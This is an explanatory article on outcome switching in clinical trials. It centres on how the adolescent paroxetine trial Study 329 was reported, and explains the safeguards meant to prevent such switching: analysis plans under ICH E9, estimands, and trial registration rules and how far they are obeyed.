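# Prespecified Analysis Plans, Trial Registration and Registered Reports as Safeguards Against Outcome Switching

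## What outcome switching is and what can be fixed in advance

Outcome switching means reporting a study by outcomes other than those the researchers had planned to use. An outcome is whatever they measure to judge a treatment or an idea, such as survival after five years or a score on a depression scale after eight weeks. Before a clinical trial starts, its investigators normally name one or two primary outcomes, which determine whether the trial succeeds, and some secondary outcomes, which provide further information. They can still change the list once the data are in, and a reader who has only the finished article cannot tell that they did. Medicine, psychology and economics have each developed ways of recording the plan early and publicly enough that later changes can be seen. In Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in adolescents, such a change is unusually well documented because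 lawsuits forced the sponsor to hand over its internal papers.

### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997, the drug company SmithKline Beecham (later part of GlaxoSmithKline) enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 centres in the United States and Canada. It randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine or a placebo. In 2001, the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors concluded in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for these patients.

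Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same trial. They had the company's records and followed its protocol, which set out the trial's design before anyone enrolled and listed two primary and six secondary outcomes. In its internal final report, the company compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 variables in two versions of the dataset, a total of 112 comparisons. Keller and colleagues then published results for eight variables. Four of these were not in the protocol or its amendments, and only those four reached statistical significance.

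Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, had already compared the two lists, using documents from a class action against the company. The table below merges their lists. The Hamilton scale is a clinician's rating of depression from 0 to 52, and the K-SADS-L is a structured psychiatric interview. The last column gives p-values for paroxetine against placebo. Smaller values are stronger evidence, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off.

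| Outcome | Protocol | 2001 article | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total Hamilton score | Primary | Reported | 0.13 |
| Responders (Hamilton score of 8 or less, or at least halved) | Primary | Reported | 0.11 |
| K-SADS-L depression scale | Secondary | Reported | 0.07 |
| Mean clinical global improvement | Secondary | Reported | 0.09 |
| Autonomous function checklist | Secondary | Left out | 0.15 |
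| Self-perception profile | Secondary | Left out | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact scale | Secondary | Left out | 0.46 |
| Relapse during maintenance | Secondary | Left out | 0.24 |
| Hamilton score of 8 or less | Absent | Added | 0.02 |
| Hamilton depressed mood item | Absent | Added | 0.001 |
| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | Absent | Added | 0.05 |
| Global improvement rating of 1 or 2 | Absent | Added | 0.02 |

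The reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues matched the company's own report on efficacy. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points, while the protocol had set 4 points as a clinically meaningful difference. The two articles differ on which of the trial's many outcomes should determine whether paroxetine worked.

A less visible change was in the order of the tests. Under the protocol, the analysts had to compare all three groups at once, and could compare pairs of groups only if that overall comparison reached significance. It did not do so for any planned outcome (for the Hamilton score, p = 0.20), so under the company's own rule nobody should have calculated the first eight p-values in the table. The company and Keller's team reported the pairwise figures and left out the overall test.

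Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of the reanalysts, David Healy, was an expert witness for plaintiffs suing over paroxetine, and that a plaintiffs' law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse documents from the Study 329 case. These conflicts of interest matter little for the efficacy results, because the reanalysts' figures agree with the company's. They could matter more for the harms results, which depend more on judgement. The protocol did not name a dictionary for coding side effects, and the company used its own, which put suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". Le Noury's team recoded the events with the standard dictionary, without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and included the weeks in which patients tapered off treatment. They counted 11 paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, compared with five in the 2001 article. They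 acknowledged that coding a few cases differently would change the totals.

After the 2001 article, the company told its sales staff that the drug showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents, and American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in a single year, according to the New York attorney general's figures in Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015). GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for this age group. The journal attached an expression of concern to the article only on 30 September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought a retraction,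 ruling on the plaintiff's standing rather than the science. The journal's own review was still unfinished, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### Four kinds of switching

Omission means leaving a planned outcome out of the publication. Keller and colleagues omitted four planned outcomes, including the self-perception profile, on which paroxetine and placebo barely differed.

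Downgrading is reporting a planned primary outcome as a secondary one, or without a rank. Drafts of the Study 329 paper from 1999 replaced the word "primary" with "depression-related", which gave the two primary outcomes the same rank as six others. A later version restored the label after a peer reviewer asked which outcomes were primary.

A planned secondary outcome can also be upgraded to primary. The first draft listed all eight of its outcomes as primary, including the K-SADS-L depression scale and the mean global improvement score, which were secondary in the protocol. The published version did not use that wording.

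A new outcome is one that no plan contained. The K-SADS-L depressed mood item, a single question from the interview, is an example.

Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, list the same four among the discrepancies between registered and published primary outcomes, along with changes in the time of assessment, such as registering a measurement at 24 hours and reporting it at one hour. They also warn that an outcome can keep its name while its definition changes, which is harder to spot. Study 329 came close to this. The protocol defined a responder as anyone whose Hamilton score fell to 8 or less or dropped by at least half, which gave p = 0.11. In the results section, Keller and colleagues wrote that paroxetine had beaten placebo on response, "i.e. primary outcome measure", but gave the figures for patients who scored 8 or less, a stricter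 definition with p = 0.02. Only the main results table reported all eight outcomes correctly.

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to change outcomes, such as finding that an instrument does not work, so a mismatch between plan and article does not prove that anyone chose the outcomes based on their results. Prieto and colleagues argue that how to judge a change depends on when it happened, whether the authors disclosed and explained it, and how it relates to the results.

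### Why the timing matters

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. For the total Hamilton score it was 0.13, so if paroxetine worked no better than placebo, about 13 in 100 such trials would show a gap at least that large by chance. A p-value is not the probability that the drug is useless, and a high p-value does not show that a drug has no effect.

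By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A significant result for a treatment that does nothing is a false positive. The threshold limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, but only for a single test chosen before seeing the data, and the risk grows with each further test. If researchers try many outcomes and report only the best one, its p-value understates how often chance alone would produce a result that strong. This is usually called p-hacking, and it can happen without bad intent.

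In a 2003 defence summarised by Jureidini and colleagues, Keller and colleagues said they believed that paroxetine worked and that the trial had missed a real effect because the Hamilton scale was a poor choice of measure. James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, similarly said that the analysis had turned up a trend and "we were looking for corroborative evidence". The argument is not absurd, since a scale can fit adolescents badly and most of the planned depression measures did lean towards the drug. But if researchers pick a measure because it came out well in their data, they cannot then test it on the same data, because it is bound to pass. Presenting a hypothesis drawn from the data as though it had come first is called hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing. Keller's team could have reported the new measures as exploratory, as leads for another trial, and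 kept the planned outcomes as the confirmatory test. Jureidini and colleagues allow that the search may have been well intentioned, but they do not think good intentions explain why the team replaced one definition of response with another.

Publication bias affects whole studies. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the published record makes the treatment look better than it is, even if every article is accurate. Psychiatric News reported that, for antidepressants in general, the effect calculated from 51 published trials was larger than the effect from all 74 trials that the researchers could trace. Fixing outcomes in advance does not help with unpublished trials unless the plan is also public.

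### Five ways to fix a plan

Any drug trial already has a protocol, which the sponsor, the investigators and an ethics committee see before the first patient enrols. Later changes are recorded as dated amendments. Study 329 had this rule, and the company filed an amendment to reduce the sample size but none for the four added outcomes. A protocol can also omit details. This one included no correction for testing several outcomes and no coding dictionary for harms. The larger gap is that outsiders may never read the protocol. Jureidini and colleagues worked from documents that a court case had made available.

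The statistical analysis plan specifies the calculations in more detail, including which patients to count, how to handle missing data and which model to fit. Statisticians write it for the sponsor and, in drug approval, for the regulator. They can finish it well after the trial has begun, provided that nobody has yet seen results by treatment group, so its value as a safeguard depends on its date. The company attributed the four added outcomes to an "analysis plan" from about two months before it unblinded the data. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for that plan but never received it. Jureidini and colleagues found no mention of the K-SADS-L mood item as an outcome in any document from before the unblinding or from the eight months after it.

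Trial registration puts a short, dated entry listing the trial's outcomes in a public database, ideally before the first participant enrols. Its weakness is that entries can be vague. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one randomised trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large apparent benefit, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. An entry that named only "bleeding" would have been compatible with all eight definitions. Registration also reveals outcome switching only if somebody compares the entry with the article.

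Outside medicine, the usual term is preregistration. A psychologist deposits a dated statement of hypotheses and methods in an online repository before seeing the data, and others can read it once it becomes public. Economists write longer versions called pre-analysis plans. Normally nobody reviews these documents for quality, so they range from a few vague lines to many pages. When the data already exist, as with a public survey, readers have to trust the author's word that they haven't looked at them.

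With a registered report, the journal's editor and peer reviewers read the plan before there are any results, and the journal accepts the article based on its question and method. A disappointing result no longer prevents publication, which weakens the motive for switching outcomes and helps counter publication bias. The authors can withdraw the article or add exploratory analyses, which they are supposed to label. A reviewer still has to check the finished article against the accepted plan.

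### How much freedom the safeguards removed

All five safeguards act on analytic flexibility, the set of defensible choices open to a researcher in collecting, analysing and reporting data. Their existence shows little about how much of that flexibility they removed. Prieto and colleagues estimated that about a third of trials had a discrepancy between planned and published outcomes, long after registration became routine. Study 329 cannot show how much flexibility the safeguards removed either, because it is only one trial, and few trials have had so many internal documents disclosed in court.

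Several kinds of evidence are available, and each has limits. In simulations, researchers generate data that contain no real effect and count how often flexible analysis finds one anyway. This shows how much damage is possible, but not how often researchers analyse data this way in practice. In many-analysts studies, independent teams use the same data to answer the same question, which measures how much results vary when nobody has an obvious reason to prefer one answer. Audits that compare plans with articles count real switches, but only those the plan was precise enough to expose, and they provide little evidence about motive. A randomised trial of enforcement, in which only some manuscripts are checked against the registry, can isolate the effect of that check, but not of registration as a whole. Comparisons of published results, before and after a rule or with and without a plan, come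 closest to testing whether these safeguards work. They are also the easiest to misread, because researchers who commit themselves in advance may differ from those who do not, and may be asking different questions.

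## How a statistical analysis plan works under ICH E9

The rules for analysis plans in drug trials come from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), since renamed the International Council for Harmonisation. Regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States use ICH to agree on common technical requirements. Each region had issued its own statistical guidance between 1988 and 1994, so a company that wanted to sell a drug in all three had to satisfy three documents. In 1995 ICH decided to write a single guideline, E9. According to Lewis (1999), in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*, 12 statisticians wrote it, four from each region, with six from industry and six from regulators. They set out principles rather than detailed procedures, and Lewis, who was one of them, describes the result as a wide consensus but not a unanimous one.

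The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the guideline as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). It is guidance, so sponsors may take another approach that satisfies the law. Study 329 had enrolled its last patient the year before.

### From protocol to unblinding

Before the trial begins, the sponsor names the primary outcome, normally just one, in the protocol and describes the main features of its analysis. The protocol also covers foreseeable problems, such as patients dropping out.

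The statistical analysis plan can be a separate, more technical document written after the protocol. The protocol might specify comparing the average change in Hamilton score after eight weeks, and the plan would add the exact model, the rule for handling a patient assessed in week nine, and the layout of the tables.

After the last patient has finished, the statisticians carry out a blind review, inspecting the data without knowing who received which treatment. They may notice that 30 patients missed the final visit or that one score is implausibly high, but they cannot tell whether excluding those patients would favour the drug. They can still decide whom to exclude, how to define an outlier, whether to transform a skewed measurement and whether to adjust for a patient characteristic that other recent research has found to matter. FDA regards such decisions as less prone to bias than later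 ones, but not immune. Recognisable side effects can reveal who took the drug, and staff who have already seen results by treatment group should not take part in the review.

If the review leads to a change in the main features of the analysis, the sponsor has to amend the protocol. Smaller changes go into the plan. The sponsor then finalises the plan, breaks the blind and keeps formal records of both dates. Outsiders lacked those records in Study 329. Even a genuine plan from before unblinding would not have made the four added outcomes confirmatory, because under E9 an analysis is confirmatory only if it appears in the protocol or an amendment, and those outcomes appeared in neither.

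After unblinding, the statisticians follow the plan, and the trial report explains any deviations and when each decision was made. Any further analyses are exploratory and cannot prove efficacy, and the report must keep them strictly separate from the planned ones. The FDA advises using them sparingly and warns that regulators are unlikely to accept a claim that rests only on exploratory subgroups. An extra analysis can legitimately check the planned result, for example by showing whether the conclusion changes after adjusting for an unforeseen difference between the groups at the start of the trial.

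### What the plan has to settle

Statisticians first choose which patients to analyse. Under the intention-to-treat principle, they analyse every randomised patient in their assigned group, whatever treatment the patient went on to take. E9's full analysis set follows this principle as closely as practicable, with a few justified exclusions, such as patients who never took a dose. The per-protocol set is the subset of patients who took enough of the treatment, provided the main measurements and had no major protocol violations.

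Excluding patients from the analysis can make an ineffective drug look effective. Suppose that such a drug causes nausea, and that 50 of 100 patients recover in both the drug and placebo groups. Twenty frail patients stop taking the drug because of the nausea, and only two of them recover. A per-protocol analysis that drops these 20 gives the drug a recovery rate of 48 out of 80, or 60%, against 50% on placebo. Randomisation had made the groups comparable, but the exclusions removed frail patients from only one of them. E9 therefore bases the primary analysis on the full analysis set in trials that aim to show a difference. It also recommends planning a per-protocol analysis, since agreement between the two makes the result more credible.

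Missing data pose a similar problem, because patients who drop out may differ from those who stay. Statisticians can carry forward a patient's last score or estimate the missing score with a model, but no method suits every trial. The sponsor should choose a method in advance, refine it at the blind review if necessary, and test how much the result depends on it.

The plan also fixes the statistical model and its covariates, which are patient characteristics the analysis adjusts for, such as age or initial severity. FDA advises against adjusting the main analysis for anything measured after randomisation, because the treatment may have affected it. If the value of an adjustment is in doubt, the unadjusted result should usually take priority. If a trial has several chances of success because it tests several outcomes or doses, the plan also needs a rule for handling them.

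An interim analysis is any comparison of the treatment groups before the trial ends. If a sponsor could analyse the data repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive would rise. The protocol therefore sets out the schedule and the stopping rules, which must keep the overall risk of a false positive at its intended level. Often an independent committee reviews the interim results and tells the investigators only whether to continue. If anyone conducts an unplanned interim analysis, the report must include the reason for it, how far it broke the blind and how much bias it may have introduced.

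### Estimands

A plan can settle all of this and still leave the question vague. If many patients stop the new drug or add another one, an intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of being assigned the drug, which may differ from the effect of taking it. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), requires sponsors to choose between such questions before the trial. An estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect that the investigators want to estimate. It specifies five attributes:

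- the treatments they compare
- the population of patients
- the variable they measure for each patient
- how they deal with intercurrent events
- the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in means

Intercurrent events, such as stopping the drug, taking another one or dying, happen after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or make it impossible. They differ from missing data because a patient who stops the drug but still attends every visit has had an intercurrent event but has no missing measurements.

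An invented trial compares a new antidepressant with placebo in adults with major depression, with 100 patients in each group. The variable is the fall in Hamilton score after eight weeks, and the summary is the difference between the groups' average falls. Doctors may give patients who are doing badly a standard antidepressant as rescue medication. Ten patients on the new drug and 40 on placebo take it. The last column below gives the statisticians' estimate of how far scores would have fallen without rescue medication.

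| Patients | Number | Average fall observed | Estimated fall without rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, no rescue | 90 | 12 | 12 |
| New drug, rescue | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Placebo, no rescue | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Placebo, rescue | 40 | 12 | 4 |

Under a treatment policy strategy, the statisticians use every observed score, whether or not the patient took rescue medication. The average fall is (90 × 12 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 11.8 points on the new drug and (60 × 10 + 40 × 12) / 100 = 10.8 on placebo, so the drug's advantage is 1.0 point. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the scores would have been if rescue medication had not been available. The average fall is then 11.2 points on the new drug and 7.6 on placebo, so the advantage is 3.6 points.

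Both calculations are correct. Patients can expect a gain of 1.0 point if doctors start with the new drug and add a standard one where needed. The 3.6-point figure estimates the new drug's effect when no other drug is available, and it depends on outcomes that nobody observed. If the rescued patients would have improved by 7 points without rescue instead of 4, the advantage would be 2.7 points. ICH therefore asks for sensitivity analyses, which vary the assumptions while keeping the question the same.

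Comparing only the patients who never took rescue medication gives another figure, 2.0. ICH considers this kind of comparison very hard to justify, because the 60 such patients on placebo probably differ from the 90 on the drug.

There are three other strategies. A composite strategy would count taking rescue medication as itself a bad outcome. A "while on treatment" strategy would count only scores from before the rescue. A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to a type of patient, such as those who would not need rescue on either treatment. It usually needs strong assumptions because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared in the other group.

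If the company could choose its strategy after unblinding, it could report 3.6 points instead of 1.0 without changing the named outcome, the patients or the date of measurement. Comparing the planned and published lists of outcomes would not reveal the change. The addendum therefore places the primary estimand in the protocol and normally requires an amendment to change it. A sponsor can still choose a question that favors its treatment at the outset, but regulators can see the choice and object to it before there are results.

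### When the sponsor gains from finding no difference

When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. The sponsor can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is not worse than the established one by more than a set margin. The trial succeeds if the confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, excludes a loss as large as the margin. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a trial that is too small will often produce one.

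The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives an example of how to set a non-inferiority margin. If earlier trials estimated the old drug's advantage over placebo at 10 to 16 points, a new drug that is 10 points worse than the old one might be no better than placebo. A margin of 4 points would preserve at least 60% of the 10-point advantage, since (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. This assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in those trials.

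Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of those who take it, the new one cures 60%, and 40% of patients recover untreated. If everyone takes their pills, the gap is 20 percentage points. If half the patients in each group never take them, the cure rates are 60% and 50%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. In a trial meant to show a difference, that shrinkage hurts the sponsor, who therefore has good reason to prevent it. In a non-inferiority trial, it can help an inferior drug pass, even if the statisticians follow their plan exactly. Enrolling patients who do not have the disease, or who would soon have recovered anyway, also shrinks the gap.

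ICH dealt with this mainly in E10, its guideline on choosing control groups, which it approved in July 2000 (Huitfeldt, 2001). The guideline's central idea is assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. In the American edition, FDA acknowledges that sponsors of non-inferiority trials may have a much weaker incentive to do the things that preserve assay sensitivity. They still have some incentive, because some errors, such as imprecise measurement, widen the confidence interval and make the trial harder to pass, and a sponsor who believes the new drug is better will want a good trial.

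E9 requires the protocol to declare a non-inferiority aim and to state the margin and justify it clinically. It also warns that the full analysis set, though cautious in other trials, generally is not in non-inferiority trials, because including patients who stopped treatment makes the two groups look more alike. Under E10, the sponsor needs evidence that similar trials have reliably distinguished the established drug from placebo, and the margin may not exceed the smallest effect the established drug can be relied on to have. The new trial should resemble the earlier ones in its patients, doses and measurements, and reviewers should check afterwards that it did.

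Some diseases do not meet these conditions. FDA lists depression among those in which effective drugs often fail to beat placebo, so no margin is safe. The remedy is a three-arm trial of the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. Comparing the established drug with placebo tests whether the trial can detect an effective drug. Study 329 had this design, and its three groups did not differ significantly on any planned outcome. Either neither drug worked in these adolescents or the trial could not detect drugs that did. Keller's team argued that the Hamilton scale had missed a real effect, which amounts to saying that the trial lacked assay sensitivity. That is possible, but a trial without assay sensitivity cannot show that paroxetine works.

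Regulators have since moved away from using the per-protocol set to check the results of non-inferiority trials. ICH pointed out in 2019 that analyzing this set may not answer any meaningful question, and EMA's draft guideline advises against using it by default. The draft relies more on estimands that keep rescue medication or a switch to the other drug from hiding a difference between treatments. It also rejects, in nearly all cases, attempts to declare after a superiority trial has failed that its aim was non-inferiority. This practice closely resembles outcome switching, except that the sponsor changes the criterion for success instead of the outcome.

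### What a plan should contain and who can read it

E9 left the contents of a plan largely to the statisticians. In 2017, Gamble, Krishan and colleagues set out a minimum list in *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials*. They had contacted 39 funders and regulators, of whom 28 replied, and found no existing guidance. Statisticians, journal editors, regulators and others then rated possible items in two rounds. Of the 54 people who completed both rounds, 40 were statisticians at registered British trial units, so the list reflects publicly funded trials more than industry practice. A panel of 12 settled the disputed items, and 55 items remained after a review and a trial run on five plans.

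Many of the items remove a specific opportunity to change the analysis after seeing the data. The plan should give the exact measurement, unit and calculation for each outcome, the method for missing data, the definition of every subgroup and the alternative method if the data do not suit the planned one. It should explain how the statisticians will code side effects, which Study 329's protocol did not specify. It should also list its revisions, with the reason for each and its timing relative to any interim analysis. Gamble and colleagues recommend writing the plan before there are any data, allowing amendments no later than the blind review and making the plan public.

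The SPIRIT checklist for trial protocols and the CONSORT checklist for published trial reports now both include an item on where readers can find the protocol and the analysis plan (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*; Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*). Under CONSORT, authors should also report outcomes and analyses that they had not prespecified, with reasons, and separate planned from post hoc analyses. Neither checklist is legally binding, and both depend on journals, funders and ethics committees to insist on them. Some journals, including *JAMA*, require authors to submit the plan with the article, but in 2017 Gamble and colleagues knew of no guidance on how reviewers should use it.

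## How trial registration became mandatory and how far it is obeyed

A registry entry contains far less than a statistical analysis plan, but anyone can read it. American legislators first asked for a registry so that seriously ill patients could find trials of experimental drugs. Registration became a check on selective reporting only after scandals over a painkiller and the class of antidepressants that includes paroxetine.

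### From patient directory to legal duty

The first US federal law to require registration was the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. It covered trials testing whether experimental drugs worked against serious or life-threatening diseases. Sponsors had to submit an entry within 21 days of protocol approval (Sheehan 2008, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, opened the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, on 29 February 2000. At first it listed mainly NIH-funded trials, according to the site's *History, Policies, and Laws*.

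Scandals over the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx) and antidepressants followed. The main article on rofecoxib left out findings on heart safety. The drug stayed on the market until 2004, although evidence linking it to heart attacks had existed since 2000, according to *Registration of published randomized trials*. GlaxoSmithKline reached an agreement with the New York attorney general over its antidepressant trials.

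In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and investigators had until 13 September to register older trials. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect and more than 40,000 by April 2007, according to *Clinical trial registration*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. No earlier rule had produced a comparable increase, though much of the first jump was probably a backlog of older trials.

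Congress followed with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency* attributes to the antidepressant scandals. The act extended registration to more kinds of trial and required sponsors to post summary results, including side effects. It also allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and the withholding of NIH grants. The detailed regulations, known as the final rule, took effect only on 18 January 2017, according to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration*. Because sponsors have a year to report, the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford University tracker, treats the law as effectively in force for results due after January 2018.

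The European Union adopted Regulation 536/2014 in April 2014 and began applying it in January 2022. Sponsors of drug trials apply for permission through a single database, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), which is also the public register. The UK had left the EU by the time the regulation applied. It relied on ethics committees, which made registration a condition of their approval, until *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* came into force on 28 April 2026. Wakelin-Smith, Lam and Carter of the UK medicines regulator write in *Around the Globe* that this is the first time UK law has included transparency requirements.

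### What an entry contains and when it is due

The editors' 2004 statement set a minimum for each entry:

- an identifying number, the funding source and a contact
- the treatments under comparison and the hypothesis
- definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes
- who may take part, and how many people the investigators plan to enrol
- the key dates, including the start and the last follow-up

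The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 20-item version of the registration data set in 2006, and the standard set now has 24 items. Under the current ICMJE policy, *Clinical Trials*, an entry is inadequate if any item is missing or uninformative.

The three main sets of rules differ in what they cover and when an entry is due.

| Rule | Trials covered | Register by | Post results by |
|---|---|---|---|
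| Journal editors, since 2005 | Any health intervention, including surgery, diet and behavioural treatment | First patient's consent | No deadline of their own |
| US law of 2007 | FDA-regulated drugs and devices with a US link, except phase 1 and device feasibility studies | 21 days after first enrolment | 12 months after primary completion |
| UK regulations, since April 2026 | Medicines | First participant's consent or 90 days after approval, whichever is earlier | 12 months after the trial ends |

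A sponsor can therefore register in time for US law but too late for the journals. The 21-day allowance adds little risk of outcome switching in a trial like Study 329, which had its main assessment after eight weeks, because no patient could have a final score by day 21. The risk is greater in a short, unblinded trial, such as one that measures bleeding an hour after surgery, because the investigators might have seen most of their data before the legal deadline.

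The deadline for results also differs, because US law counts one year from primary completion and the UK regulations count one year from the end of the trial. Primary completion is the date on which the investigators examine or treat the last participant for the primary outcome. If that happens on 1 March 2027 in a trial that follows patients until 31 December, the primary results are due on 1 March 2028 under US law and on 31 December 2028 under the UK regulations. The American term causes confusion because the statute uses only the phrase "completion date". In a warning letter to the drug company Duchesnay, FDA had to explain that this means primary completion.

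ICMJE does not accept every legal registration. The EU's CTIS does not make phase 1 trials, the small early studies of safety and dose, public in the way ICMJE requires. American law lets device makers keep some entries in a "lock box" until the device is approved, and ICMJE tells investigators to opt out of this. The UK does not accept CTIS because the public cannot use it to identify trials taking place in the UK, according to the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics review in England. A company testing a drug in both the EU and the UK therefore needs a second entry. Under UK law, phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers automatically get a deferral of 30 months after the trial ends.

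### What registration leaves out

When investigators first register a trial, they must name the primary outcome but do not have to give the statistical model, the rule for missing data or the estimand. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, note that complete analysis plans are neither required nor common on ClinicalTrials.gov at registration. The final rule requires sponsors to upload the protocol and the analysis plan only when they submit the results. Readers can then compare the plan with the reported analysis, but they have to trust the dates on the documents.

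Sponsors may also change an entry at any time, and in the US they must update it at least once a year, according to Georgia Tech's *ClinicalTrial.gov Requirements*. Updates are necessary because recruitment slows and hospitals join or leave, but an investigator can also use an update to replace a registered outcome after seeing the data. The registry keeps every earlier version, but its main page shows the latest, so readers have to open the history to find the original. Decker and Ottaviani attribute this to the registry's main purpose, which was to make all trials visible, including unsuccessful ones that no journal would publish.

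The UK regulations go a little further by classing a change to a trial's primary objective, or new measurements for its primary endpoint, as "substantial modifications" to the trial's approval. This gives regulators a record of the change separate from the public registry entry.

### How many trials are registered on time

Unregistered trials are difficult to count because they are missing from the registries. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, instead used the protocols of 347 randomised trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. They searched registries and journals for each trial about eight and a half years after approval.

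| | Industry (181 trials) | Non-industry (166 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Registered after the first patient joined | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| Results in a registry | 84.5% | 10.2% |
| Results in a registry or journal | 91.7% | 66.3% |

Altogether, 7.8% of industry trials and 23.5% of other trials broke the journals' rule. The rates had barely changed since a 2012 sample. Some of the 20 trials with no entry may never have enrolled anyone, which would make the true figure lower. "Late" also covers both trials registered a day after their first patient and trials registered just before the article was submitted. A one-day delay would do little harm, but ICMJE holds that registering just before submission serves none of the policy's purposes.

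The journals' condition affects only people who want to publish. Of the 20 unregistered trials, 18 had no journal article. Journals may have rejected some of them, but investigators who abandon a trial have no reason to register it to satisfy a journal. The law does not require registration for many university trials either. Drugs were tested in 84.5% of the industry trials but only 35.5% of the others, which more often tested surgery, devices or behavioural treatments. Legal coverage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because companies are also more used to regulators and have staff to deal with them.

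All the protocols predate the American final rule and the new UK and Swiss laws, so the review cannot show whether those laws have helped. More than half of the protocols came from Switzerland, where a separate count that Speich and colleagues cite found that 9% of trials approved between 2016 and 2020 were unregistered. This count gives no sign of improvement before the new rules.

The share of trials with available results rose from 59.3% of those approved between 2000 and 2003 to 81.9% of those approved in 2012. The rise coincided with mandatory registration, though other things also changed in those years. It has since stopped, with results available for 79.5% of trials approved in 2016, measured at the same interval after approval as the 2012 trials.

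### Missing results and unused penalties

In April 2026 FDA reported that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the US reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, from the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, gives 21.5%, based on an independent tracking tool. The two figures differ partly because the law covers only certain trials, and whether a trial qualifies can depend on details in its files, so two reasonable counts can start from different lists. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that FDA did not say what period its analysis covered, so outsiders cannot reconcile the figures.

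Some trials that post no results in a registry publish them in a journal instead. Of the 110 non-industry trials with reported results in the sample from Speich and colleagues, only 17 had posted them in a registry. The rest had reported them only in journals, where, as Study 329 showed, authors have more room to choose what to report.

In the European and Canadian sample, universities and hospitals appear to be a larger source of missing results than companies. A third of non-industry trials had no results available anywhere, against 8.3% of industry trials. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". That certainly happens, but in this sample all 12 trials that stopped because the treatment was unlikely to prove effective had industry sponsors and had made their results available. Of the 49 that stopped because too few patients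 joined, 19 had published nothing. TranspariMED's explanation is that academics gain little in their careers from writing up an unsuccessful trial.

To enforce the rules, FDA first sends a Pre-Notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can issue a Notice of Noncompliance, and it may impose fines if the sponsor does not take adequate action within 30 days. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight Notices of Noncompliance since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists two doctors and a foundation as well as companies. As of July 2026, it showed no fines.

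Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, had petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA began publishing its Pre-Notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

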